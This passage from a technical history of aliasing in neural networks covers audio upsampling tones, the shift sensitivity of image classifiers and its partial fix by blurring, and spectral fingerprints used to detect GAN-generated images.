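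It is unclear how much the effect matters in general. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) compared discriminators with different ways of reducing resolution and found no significant bias towards any range of frequencies. Odena and colleagues had claimed only that discriminators cause the pattern in some cases.

Classifiers have uneven gradients too. Kinoshita and Kiya showed a checkerboard in the gradients of a small classifier and removed it by averaging over 2 × 2 pixels before each strided layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this raised the test accuracy of all four classifiers they tried, in one case from 81.2% to 86.2%. They attributed the gain to smoother gradients, but averaging before subsampling is also a low-pass filter, so reduced aliasing in the forward pass could explain some or all of it.

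### The same fault in sound

In audio, the checkerboard pattern becomes a tone. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (Donahue, McAuley and Puckette, 2018) introduced WaveGAN, which adapts an image generator to produce about one second of audio. Its five transposed convolutions each raise the sampling rate fourfold, ending at 16,000 samples per second. Their kernels are 25 samples long, which is not a multiple of 4, so one output in four receives seven contributions and the others receive six. A layer that goes from 1,000 to 4,000 samples per second can add a pattern that repeats every four samples, which is a tone of 1,000 Hz.

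Donahue and colleagues repeated the test with random weights, this time measuring the output. They initialized the generator 1,000 times, fed a single impulse into its first convolutional layer each time, and averaged the spectra of the outputs. The average had sharp peaks at multiples of the layers' sampling rates, including 250 Hz, 1,000 Hz and 4,000 Hz. Trained versions of WaveGAN often had a pitched noise near the musical note B (247 Hz and its octaves).

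A discriminator can learn to reject images with checkerboards because real photographs rarely contain regular patterns. Such patterns are common in real sound, so a 1,000 Hz tone does not by itself show that a clip was generated. But the peaks of the artificial tone always fall at the same places in the clip, and a discriminator can recognize generated sound from this alone. Donahue and colleagues feared that this shortcut would interfere with the rest of the training, so they introduced phase shuffle, which shifts each feature map in the discriminator by a small random number of samples before the next layer. This makes the tone's fixed position useless as a clue, though it does not filter the tone out of the generator's output.

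Donahue and colleagues judged their results mainly by the inception score, which is high when a classifier recognizes each clip confidently and all the categories occur equally often. For spoken digits, phase shuffle raised the score from 4.12 to 4.67, while real test recordings scored 8.01. Replacing transposed convolutions with nearest-neighbour interpolation lowered it to 3.77. Because the score depends on whether the classifier can recognize the digit, a background hum may lower it only slightly. They also suggested that the extra frequencies from upsampling may help a generator produce fine detail.

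*MelGAN* (2019), a later sound generator, used kernels twice as long as the stride to make the overlap even. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020), Pons, Pascual and colleagues showed that MelGAN's untrained layers still produce tones, because the same random weights repeat at every stride. They also trained networks to separate songs into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. Training compensated for much of the problem, but in informal listening the tones returned in silent passages and with sounds unlike the training data. Test recordings that resemble the training data would therefore tend to understate the fault.

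In *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021), Pons, Serrà and colleagues asked ten expert listeners to rate the separation of four songs on a scale of 1 to 5. The table compares the listeners' ratings with SDR, the usual score for this task, which measures in decibels how strong the wanted signal is relative to the errors.

| Upsampling method | SDR (higher is better) | Listeners' rating |
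|---|---|---|
| Sub-pixel convolution with normalization | 5.44 | 2.48 |
| Transposed convolution without overlap | 5.39 | 2.70 |
| Interleaving of odd and even samples | 5.31 | 2.45 |
| Inserted zeros, then convolution | 5.23 | 2.83 |
| Nearest-neighbour interpolation, then convolution | 5.17 | 3.30 |

Listeners most liked the method with the lowest SDR of the five and rated the one with the best SDR among the worst. They rated overall quality, so the test does not isolate the effect of the tones. Pons and colleagues think nearest-neighbour interpolation did well because it weakens exactly the frequencies at which the tones appear.

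Transposed convolutions remain common in audio. In *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that these layers still cause ringing at constant frequencies, and that replacing them with simple interpolation reduces sound quality. They instead insert zeros and apply a fixed low-pass filter, so removing the unwanted frequencies no longer depends on what the layer learns.

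## 2018 to 2019: One-pixel shifts change what classifiers answer

A classifier outputs a label and a probability, so its sampling fault leaves no visible or audible pattern and shows only when someone compares the outputs for shifted copies of a photograph. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem made this comparison in 2018. In one of their examples, a one-pixel shift sharply lowers the probability InceptionResNetV2 assigns to the correct class. They published the final version of the study in 2019, after Zhang had proposed a repair that they could also test.

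### Four ways to shift a photograph

To find out how common such cases are, Azulay and Weiss drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set and downloaded six trained networks. VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the software library Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from another library, PyTorch. The networks take images of a fixed size, typically 224 × 224 pixels, while the photographs vary in size, so there are several ways to fit one to the other. Azulay and Weiss made their pairs of images in four ways:

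- They cut a random square from the photograph and resized it, as developers do in training, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel and cut again.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long, placed it at random on a black background, and then moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colors blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101.

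People cannot see the difference between the two images in any of these pairs. Moving the crop removes a strip of pixels on one side and adds one on the other, so the network might be reacting to new content. The small photographs keep all their content but have unusual surroundings. Answers changed in both kinds of test, so neither new content nor unusual surroundings can explain the whole effect. The table gives the share of photographs whose top label changed.

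| Network | Moved crop | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

Azulay and Weiss chose each shift without looking at the network's prediction, whereas an attacker would search for shifts that fool the network. Even so, the highest rates came close to 30%.

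A tiny change in probability can also flip a label if two classes were almost tied. To check for this, they measured how much the top class's probability changed. For the small photographs on black, it changed by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, too much for near-ties to explain.

In Keras, ResNet50 is more accurate than VGG16 (75.9% against 71.5%), but its predictions changed almost three times as often, so a more accurate network can be less stable. In PyTorch, however, the two networks hardly differ. ResNet50 has the same design in both libraries, but its predictions changed on 6% of the shifted crops in one and 14% in the other, so the layers alone do not determine the rate.

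### Sensitivity grows with depth

If subsampling causes the changes, they should become more frequent as a signal passes through more strided layers. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training small classifiers to name the object from the feature maps at different layers of each network. With maps from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Azulay and Weiss attribute the rise to both subsampling and nonlinearities, which also accumulate with depth.

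The feature maps fit this account. In VGG16, the last map is blurred, and its sum stays roughly the same when the object in the paper's example moves. In the two more modern networks, the deep maps are sharper. Some respond to the object in one position and not at all in another, like the detector that fires only when an eye is exactly centred in its field of view.

Removing the subsampling is a better test of the cause. Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one with strided layers and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the network without strides was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken photographs on a black background, which it had never seen in training. Removing strides requires more computation because every layer then works at full resolution, and Azulay and Weiss did not consider this feasible for large images.

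The pattern of sensitivity across larger shifts also points to subsampling. VGG16 ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues replaced these layers with an average over all positions. This reduced the average relative performance loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05 on a 160-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy still rose and fell regularly with the size of the shift, peaking at multiples of the pooling stride. Averaging the last feature map therefore reduces the sensitivity but does not eliminate it. ResNet50 already ends with this kind of averaging, and it was no more stable than VGG16 in Azulay and Weiss's tests.

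### Photographer's bias

Training on random crops could teach a network smooth filters that leave little to alias. Azulay and Weiss asked why this doesn't happen.

They answer that the training loss measures errors only on shifted copies of the training photographs. A network can reduce the loss to zero by becoming invariant to shifts of those photographs, and this invariance may carry over only to similar ones.

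The training photographs are also much alike. People tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" category and found that nearly all the pictures are centered close-ups of the face. They call this photographer's bias.

If invariance holds only for pictures that resemble the training photographs, classifiers' answers should be less stable for pictures of unusual size. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of photographs placed on a background. At about 220 pixels, close to most of the networks' input size, a one-pixel change altered the answer roughly 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, the rate for the modern networks was about 30%.

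They also tested ordinary crops, because small photographs on a background are artificial. To measure how typical each test photograph was, they took its features from just before ResNet50's last layer and averaged their correlation with those of the ten closest matches in the whole training set. By this measure, a terrier that fills the frame is typical, unlike one seen from a distance among other objects. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even though the crops came from the same procedure as in training.

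A simpler explanation for part of this result is that a network is less confident about unusual pictures, and any small disturbance is more likely to flip an uncertain answer. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence predicts which photographs are unstable, but apparently less well than typicality does.

Photographer's bias helps explain why test accuracy did not reveal the fault. ImageNet's test photographs share the bias of its training photographs, so most of them are the kind of picture on which the network has learned to be stable. Even a test set made up entirely of new images may cover only the narrow range of positions and sizes in which a network works well.

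Accuracy scores obscure much of the remaining sensitivity to shifts. They count each photograph once, in one position, and shifts correct some wrong answers as well as spoiling right ones. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. The number of right answers therefore fell by only 76, although 1,312 answers had changed between right and wrong.

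### A blur between the maximum and the subsampling

Zhang's repair acts between the two steps of max-pooling, taking the maximum and subsampling. On his example signal, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which wraps around at the end, the maxima at every position are

0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

Shifting the input by one place only switches which half of these values the layer keeps, so all the damage happens in the subsampling. Zhang therefore blurs the maxima first. With the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, they become

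0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75.

Either half now adds up to 3, whereas without the blur the sums were 2 and 4.

The same change works for a strided convolution. The layer computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, blurs the result and then subsamples. In average pooling, Zhang replaces the equal weights with a smoother filter.

To measure the effect, Zhang used consistency, the share of cases in which a classifier gives the same answer to two shifted copies of one image:

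consistency = P( F(shift₁(x)) = F(shift₂(x)) ),

where x is a random test image and the two shifts are random too. Networks with equal accuracy can differ widely on this measure, because it also depends on whether their errors stay with the same photographs.

Zhang tested blurs that were two, three and five pixels wide on ImageNet. They raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively, and its accuracy from 76.2% by 0.7 to 0.9 points. For comparison, the 101-layer version of ResNet is only 0.6 points more consistent than the 50-layer version. Consistency and accuracy rose in all nine networks he tried, with every filter. He had not expected the gain in accuracy, because blurring removes information.

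Zhang compared networks he trained himself with pretrained ones, so differences in training could have contributed to these gains. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, trained the 101-layer ResNet with and without blurs under the same settings. Consistency still rose, from 90.6% to 91.6% with a three-pixel blur and to 91.8% with a five-pixel one, so that gain is well supported. Accuracy depended on the filter, rising from 77.7% to 78.4% with the three-pixel blur but not changing with the five-pixel one.

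Zou and colleagues argued that a single blur for the whole image is a compromise, because a blur strong enough for noisy areas smears edges elsewhere. Their layer computes a separate filter for each location and group of feature maps. With three-pixel filters it reached 79.0% accuracy, and it was as consistent as the fixed blur or slightly more so.

### When accuracy and consistency disagree

Zhang trained a version of VGG on CIFAR-10, with and without shifted copies of the training images. This table compares the network without a blur to the one with his widest blur (seven pixels). All figures are percentages.

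| Shifted copies in training | Blur | Accuracy, images unshifted | Accuracy, images randomly shifted | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 91.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| No | Seven pixels | 93.0 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Yes | None | 93.4 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Yes | Seven pixels | 93.2 | 93.2 | 98.8 |

When the network is trained without shifted copies, the blur removes more than four fifths of the disagreements, and accuracy no longer depends on whether the test images have moved. The network with the blur would also score higher on an ordinary accuracy test.

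When networks are trained on shifted copies, as developers usually do, the blur still removes almost two thirds of the disagreements, but accuracy on shifted images falls from 93.8% to 93.2%. A developer who chooses by accuracy will therefore choose the network without the blur, even though it is less consistent. The difference in accuracy is small and could partly be chance, but leaderboards rank networks by differences of this size.

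In another experiment, Zhang used the three-pixel and five-pixel blurs only as starting weights and let training adjust them. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with the three-pixel blur and from 98.4% to 97.3% with the five-pixel one. Zhang comments that a network can learn shift invariance but "there is no explicit incentive to do so". This is a small example of a specification gap, in which training partly undid the designer's safeguard because the loss did not include shift invariance.

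The repair also helped a network that turns labelled plans of building fronts into photographs. In the original network, a window could change from two vertical bars to one and back as the plan moved sideways. Adding blurs to the downsampling and upsampling layers made the output follow the shift more closely, raising the similarity between shifted and unshifted results from 29.0 to as much as 34.4 decibels. Unlike a classifier, though, this network has to produce detailed images, and the strongest blurs removed some of the detail they need.

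### Why the blur is only a partial repair

On ImageNet, most of the disagreements remain after blurring. ResNet50 with a five-pixel blur gives different answers for 8.7% of pairs, compared with 10.8% without it. Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's networks and found that the blur made relatively little difference. With small photographs on a background, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, answers were stable for typical photographs but changed up to 20% of the time for the least typical ones.

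They think the nonlinearities are responsible, and give a small example. Two signals each contain a single 1, at positions one step apart. A five-pixel filter with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 blurs each signal, and then the layer keeps every other value.

| | Original | Blurred | Subsampled | 5 subtracted, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
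| Second signal | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 1 |

After the subsampling, the sum still does not depend on the position of the 1, so the blur has worked as intended. But the next layer acts on each value separately, and the values differ. A threshold of 5 lies above both 4s and below the 6, so the feature disappears in one position and survives in the other. (Azulay and Weiss list the surviving value as 6, its size before the subtraction, which leads to the same conclusion.)

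Even a perfect low-pass filter would not guarantee shift invariance. If the input is a single 1 among zeros, the output after filtering and subsampling can also be a single 1 among zeros. Shifting the input by one pixel then gives two values of 0.64 with smaller values on both sides, some of them negative. Both outputs add up to 1, but if the next layer subtracts 0.8 and applies ReLU, the first keeps a value of 0.2 and the second becomes all zeros. Whether a network with blurs is invariant to shifts therefore depends on the weights and thresholds it learns.

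This proves that a blur cannot guarantee invariance, but not that ReLU causes most of the remaining changes. To save computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet without a blur, so aliasing can still occur there. His filters also weaken high frequencies without removing them completely. Azulay and Weiss did not measure these causes separately.

They also tried adding more varied images to the training set. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background. The network became more stable mainly for images made the same way, with no sign that it had learned invariance in general.

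Later designs guarantee exact invariance to certain kinds of shift. Azulay and Weiss warned that such guarantees might lower scores on data with photographer's bias, where the subject is nearly always large and central. In such data, the subject's size and position help to identify it, but a fully invariant network cannot use its position.

### A test that needs no labels

Researchers can measure consistency, unlike accuracy, without labeling the test images. If a network classifies a photograph as "terrier" and a shifted copy as "sheep", at least one classification is wrong, whatever the photograph shows. Researchers can therefore run the test on any image, including atypical ones that benchmarks lack.

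Software engineers had been using this kind of test for two decades. It addresses the oracle problem, which is that many programs produce outputs nobody can practically check for correctness. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking how the outputs of several runs relate to one another. In one of its examples, a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, a tester can hardly verify that the route is the shortest, but the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program reports two different distances, it contains an error. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and shift invariance, F(shift(x)) = F(x), is one too.

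Chen and colleagues also recommended building new tests from those that a program has already passed. They describe a faulty search program that looks for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. A tester who stopped there would miss the fault, because the program cannot find either of the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40. Similarly, a photograph that a network labels correctly can be used to build a second test, but accuracy measures only the result of the first.

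Some researchers applied the method to neural networks at about the same time as Azulay and Weiss. *DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool that transforms the input images of networks for self-driving cars and checks relations between the outputs, so it does not need a detailed specification of correct driving. Dwarakanath, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, used the method to look for programming mistakes in image classifiers. The shift test also detects a fault that is not a programming mistake, a strided layer without a blur. The code for such a layer does what the designer intended, but the test compares the network's behavior with a requirement, not with the design.

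Passing the test is not enough, because a network that labels every image "terrier" has a consistency of 100%. The tester also has to choose a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer. A large shift can push the subject out of the frame, and *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) points out that rotating a picture can change the correct answer to a question about which way a squirrel is climbing. Most importantly, someone has to think of the requirement before anyone can test it.

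### The same test on later models

Larger models and training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image, using 1,000 photographs in which the subject stays fully visible. They measured consistency and, as a stricter test, the share of photographs for which *no* shift of up to one pixel changes the answer.

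They also applied the stricter test to the networks' features, because many other systems use these features for tasks such as image search. Here, the features pass if they identify the same picture as the most similar out of 1,300 others in the same category. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network | Consistency of labels | Labels that no shift changes | Closest matches that no shift changes |
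|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 62.4 |

DINOv2's labels are far more stable than ResNet50's. But for more than a third of the photographs, some one-pixel shift still changes which picture is the closest match by DINOv2's features. Features can change while the label stays the same, so testing only labels understates the instability.

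OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, which divide images into patches, another form of coarse sampling. Shifman and Weiss attribute regular oscillations in DINOv2's outputs to these patches. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that several other vision transformers also lose accuracy under realistic shifts.

Models that answer questions about images are also sensitive to shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one side around to the other. At least one shift changed the answer of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 19% of the images, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%. Newer models have since replaced both. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more stable. Neither group traced the changes to a particular layer, so aliasing may be only one of the causes.

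Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to be right about images for which their answers stayed the same under small changes. This pattern carried over between models, so the stability of a small open model's answers could be used to predict, without any labels, which questions a large commercial model would answer correctly.

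## 2019 to 2021: Generated images carry a fingerprint in their spectrum

By 2019, several of the best image generators, including ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, had replaced transposed convolutions with interpolation (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*). This removed the visible checkerboards but left a fainter regular trace. Researchers in image forensics, who study where pictures come from and whether someone has altered them, found the trace by averaging many generated images and by computing their spectra. They soon disagreed about whether the upsampling layers make such a trace unavoidable.

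### Averaging many images

Forensic analysts can often identify the camera that took a photograph, because small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar pattern in generated images.

For this purpose, the content of a picture is a disturbance. They therefore applied a denoising filter f to each generated image Xᵢ, which keeps the main content, and subtracted the result from the image:

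Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ).

They assumed that this residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint F and a random remainder Wᵢ, and estimated the fingerprint by averaging N residuals:

F ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

The fingerprint is the same in every residual, so averaging preserves it. The remainders partly cancel. If they are independent, averaging N residuals reduces their typical size by a factor of √N, which is about 23 for 512 residuals.

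Marra and colleagues first tried this on two networks, a CycleGAN that turns pictures of oranges into apples and a ProGAN that generates kitchens. When they averaged only a few residuals, remnants of the pictures dominated. With 512, each network's average settled into its own nearly periodic pattern. New images correlated clearly with their own network's fingerprint but not with the other's. A randomly chosen same-network correlation was higher than a randomly chosen cross-network one 99.0% of the time for the CycleGAN and 99.8% for the ProGAN.

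A larger test covered 20 sets of generated images and photographs from two cameras. Marra and colleagues assigned each image to the source with the closest fingerprint and were right 90.3% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Most mistakes involved two sets from the same StarGAN generator, one of male faces and one of smiling faces. Networks with the same architecture but different training data had distinct but somewhat similar fingerprints. Marra and colleagues did not determine how a fingerprint depends on a network's layers and weights.

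Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, showed that a network's weights strongly affect the fingerprint it leaves in its images. They trained ten ProGANs on the same faces with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. A classifier trained to assign each image to one of the ten networks or to the real photographs was right 99.1% of the time. Changing a single training image also produced a distinguishable network. As a check, they trained two networks with identical starting weights, and the classifier could not tell them apart.

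The architecture therefore cannot account for the whole fingerprint. The fingerprint is also not confined to high frequencies. When Yu and colleagues shrank the faces to 8 × 8 pixels, the classifier still identified the source 67% of the time, against 9% for guessing. But the nearly periodic part of the pattern has a more general cause in how generators enlarge their feature maps.

### Inserting zeros copies the spectrum

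Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, worked out what upsampling does to a spectrum. (This is Xu Zhang. The Zhang who put a blur before subsampling is Richard Zhang.) Take a row x(n) and insert a zero after each value to get a row x′ of twice the length. Only the even positions of x′ contribute to its Fourier transform, so

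X′(f) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πif · 2n) = X(2f),

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel of the longer row. The spectrum X repeats whenever its frequency rises by 1, because n is a whole number. Therefore

X′(f + ½) = X(2f + 1) = X(2f) = X′(f).

The longer row contains two equally strong copies of the old spectrum, one at frequencies up to 0.25 cycles per pixel and the other around 0.5. For example, a wave of 0.2 in the short row becomes a wave of 0.1 with a duplicate at 0.4. An image's spectrum is usually strongest at frequency zero, which represents the average brightness, and the duplicate of that peak lands at 0.5, the Nyquist limit.

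Suppose the filter applied after inserting zeros weakens this duplicate but doesn't remove it, and the network then doubles the resolution again. The second doubling halves every frequency and adds a duplicate 0.5 higher. Frequency zero again produces 0 and 0.5, while the weakened duplicate at 0.5 produces 0.25 and 0.75. Pictures of spectra usually put frequency zero in the middle, with −0.5 at the left edge and 0.5 at the right. Since 0.75 is equivalent to −0.25, the weakened duplicate appears as two spots, at 1/4 and 3/4 of the width.

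Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at exactly these places in the spectrum of a face made by a generator with two upsampling layers. A pattern with a frequency of 0.25 repeats every four pixels, so the spots correspond to the four-pixel pattern that Odena and colleagues had derived by counting overlaps. A third doubling would add spots at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8.

To prevent all this, the filter would have to remove every frequency above 0.25, which no short filter can do. The response of a filter with k weights is a polynomial of degree k − 1, so the filter can remove at most k − 1 frequencies completely and only weakens the rest. The three weights ¼, ½ and ¼, which amount to bilinear interpolation, completely remove the wave at 0.5. But a wave at 0.4 in the small grid becomes a wave at 0.2 with a duplicate at 0.3. The filter keeps 65% of the wave and 35% of the duplicate, so the duplicate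 is still more than half as strong as the wave.

This explains how interpolation can remove visible checkerboards but leave the trace. In a flat area, the only duplicate is at 0.5, and both bilinear and nearest-neighbor interpolation remove it. Wherever the feature map varies, weaker duplicates remain.

### Why eyes and standard scores miss the pattern

Take an image of 256 × 256 pixels with gray levels from 0 to 255, and add a checkerboard that raises half the pixels by one level and lowers the other half by one. People would hardly notice such a faint pattern. Every pixel is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1, and the PSNR is

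10 · log₁₀(255² / 1) ≈ 48 decibels,

which counts as an excellent match. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 gray levels has a mean squared error of 25 and a PSNR of 34 decibels. Adding the checkerboard to an image that already has this noise raises the error from 25 to 26 and lowers the PSNR by less than 0.2 decibels.

At the checkerboard's frequency, all 65,536 terms of its Fourier sum have the same sign, so they add up to 65,536. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of 5 · √65,536 = 1,280. The checkerboard's sum is therefore about 51 times as large as the noise's. In an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the factor would be about 205.

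Frank and colleagues note that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency. The picture itself therefore contributes little at high frequencies, so a regular pattern stands out there.

FID has a different weakness. It compares features from Inception, a network trained to classify objects in ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues measured how well such features separate images from different sources by dividing the distance between sources by the distance within a single source. For ProGANs that differed only in their starting weights, the ratio was 1.10 for Inception's features and 80 for the features of their own classifier. The comparison favors their classifier, which they had trained to separate the sources, but it does show that generated images can contain a consistent, easily learned pattern that hardly affects the features FID uses.

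### Detecting generated images by their spectrum

If upsampling leaves a trace in the spectrum, a detector should do better with spectra than with pixels. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a network to recognize pictures made by CycleGAN, one on pixels and the other on the logarithm of the spectrum, using only pictures of horses. Across 14 kinds of picture, including street scenes and paintings, the pixel version averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum version 92.9%. The advantage disappeared when they trained on apples or oranges. They attribute this to heavy compression of the original photographs, which had left few high frequencies for the detector to learn from.

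Three further experiments connect the detector's success to the upsampling layers:

- Zhang and colleagues built AutoGAN, a network with CycleGAN's layers that only tries to reproduce the photograph it receives. A detector trained on real horses and AutoGAN's copies of them reached 94.0% on CycleGAN's pictures, without having seen any of these in training.
- They replaced the transposed convolutions in CycleGAN with nearest-neighbor interpolation. A detector trained on pictures from the original version recognized others like them with 93.1% accuracy, but reached only 54.0% on pictures from the new version, little better than guessing.
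- The spectrum detector trained on CycleGAN was right about every picture from StarGAN, which also has two transposed convolutions. On GauGAN, which uses nearest-neighbor interpolation five times, it did no better than chance.

Frank and colleagues varied the upsampling method in StyleGAN, a stronger generator. They trained it three times on photographs of bedrooms, using nearest-neighbor interpolation, its usual bilinear interpolation, and the five-pixel blur that Richard Zhang had used in classifiers. They tested how obvious the trace was with a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its input was either the pixels or their discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

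| Upsampling method | From pixels | From frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 74.8 | 98.2 |
| Bilinear | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Five-pixel blur | 52.6 | 84.2 |

Stronger filters made the pictures harder to detect, as one would expect if upsampling causes the trace. With the five-pixel blur, the average spectrum looked almost clean, but the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. Frank and colleagues found that the frequencies it relied on still formed a grid. A more complex classifier recognized the pictures from all three versions without error.

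Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, reduced the spectrum to a simple curve by adding up its power over all directions at each distance from the center. A standard classifier trained on 16 labeled faces separated real from generated high-resolution faces perfectly. The real and generated faces came from different collections, so differences in compression or processing may have helped. For a second dataset, they generated the faces themselves with four GANs trained on the same photographs, and again reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 85% on frames from manipulated videos, which have lower resolution and contain real surroundings.

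These detectors target frequencies that upsampling affects. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Richard Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead trained an ordinary ResNet50 on the pixels of 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, and tested it on ten other methods. In one version of the training, each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of being compressed as a JPEG. The table gives average precision, which is 100 if the detector ranks every generated image above every real one and about 50 if it ranks them at random.

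| Source of the test images | Plain training | Training with blur and compression |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 95.4 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| CRN (pictures from labeled plans) | 93.5 | 98.9 |
| IMLE (pictures from labeled plans) | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| SITD (brightening dark photographs) | 96.2 | 92.7 |
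| SAN (enlarging photographs) | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| Face replacement in videos | 98.2 | 66.3 |

A third version of the detector, trained with less frequent blurring and compression, scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper. Generators with different losses, tasks and training data must therefore have something in common. All of them alternate convolution with upsampling, but this doesn't prove that the common feature is the duplicated spectrum. Wang and colleagues computed average spectra and saw dots or lines for most of the generators, but few for BigGAN and ProGAN. ProGAN was the only generator used to train the detector, so the detector can hardly have relied on these patterns alone.

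The results with blurring also support this. Blurring removes high frequencies, yet the detector still recognized blurred ProGAN images perfectly, and training with blur and compression improved its results on six of the ten other methods. The large drop for SAN is also consistent with this, because an enlarged photograph differs from a real one only in its high frequencies. In these studies, "fingerprint" can therefore mean regular spots in the spectrum, a wrong amount of power at high frequencies, or less regular patterns that depend on the network's weights.

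Detection was also less reliable than the best figures suggest. JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' detector trained on horse images from 92.9% to 48.1%, although retraining with compressed images raised it to 89.3%. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for practical use.

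### Does the architecture force the error?

Durall and colleagues took these results as evidence that the usual upsampling methods prevent a generator from reproducing the spectrum of its training data, an effect they called "independent of the underlying architecture". They trained a small network to restore photographs that had been shrunk to half their size. Transposed convolution gave the restored photographs too much power at high frequencies, and interpolation gave them too little. Adding a loss term that penalized a wrong spectrum didn't correct this when one or three layers of 3 × 3 filters followed the upsampling, but it largely did with three layers of 5 × 5 filters.

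The four GANs compared were trained differently, but all used transposed convolutions. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether a GAN with another upsampling method would have the same fault.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) tested this in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned from the sampling theorem that a generator's inner layers, which work at lower resolutions, cannot represent the highest frequencies of the final image, so errors at those frequencies should come from the last upsampling step. They took three GANs with the same layers but different losses (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) and replaced only that step, trying several filter sizes and numbers of layers.

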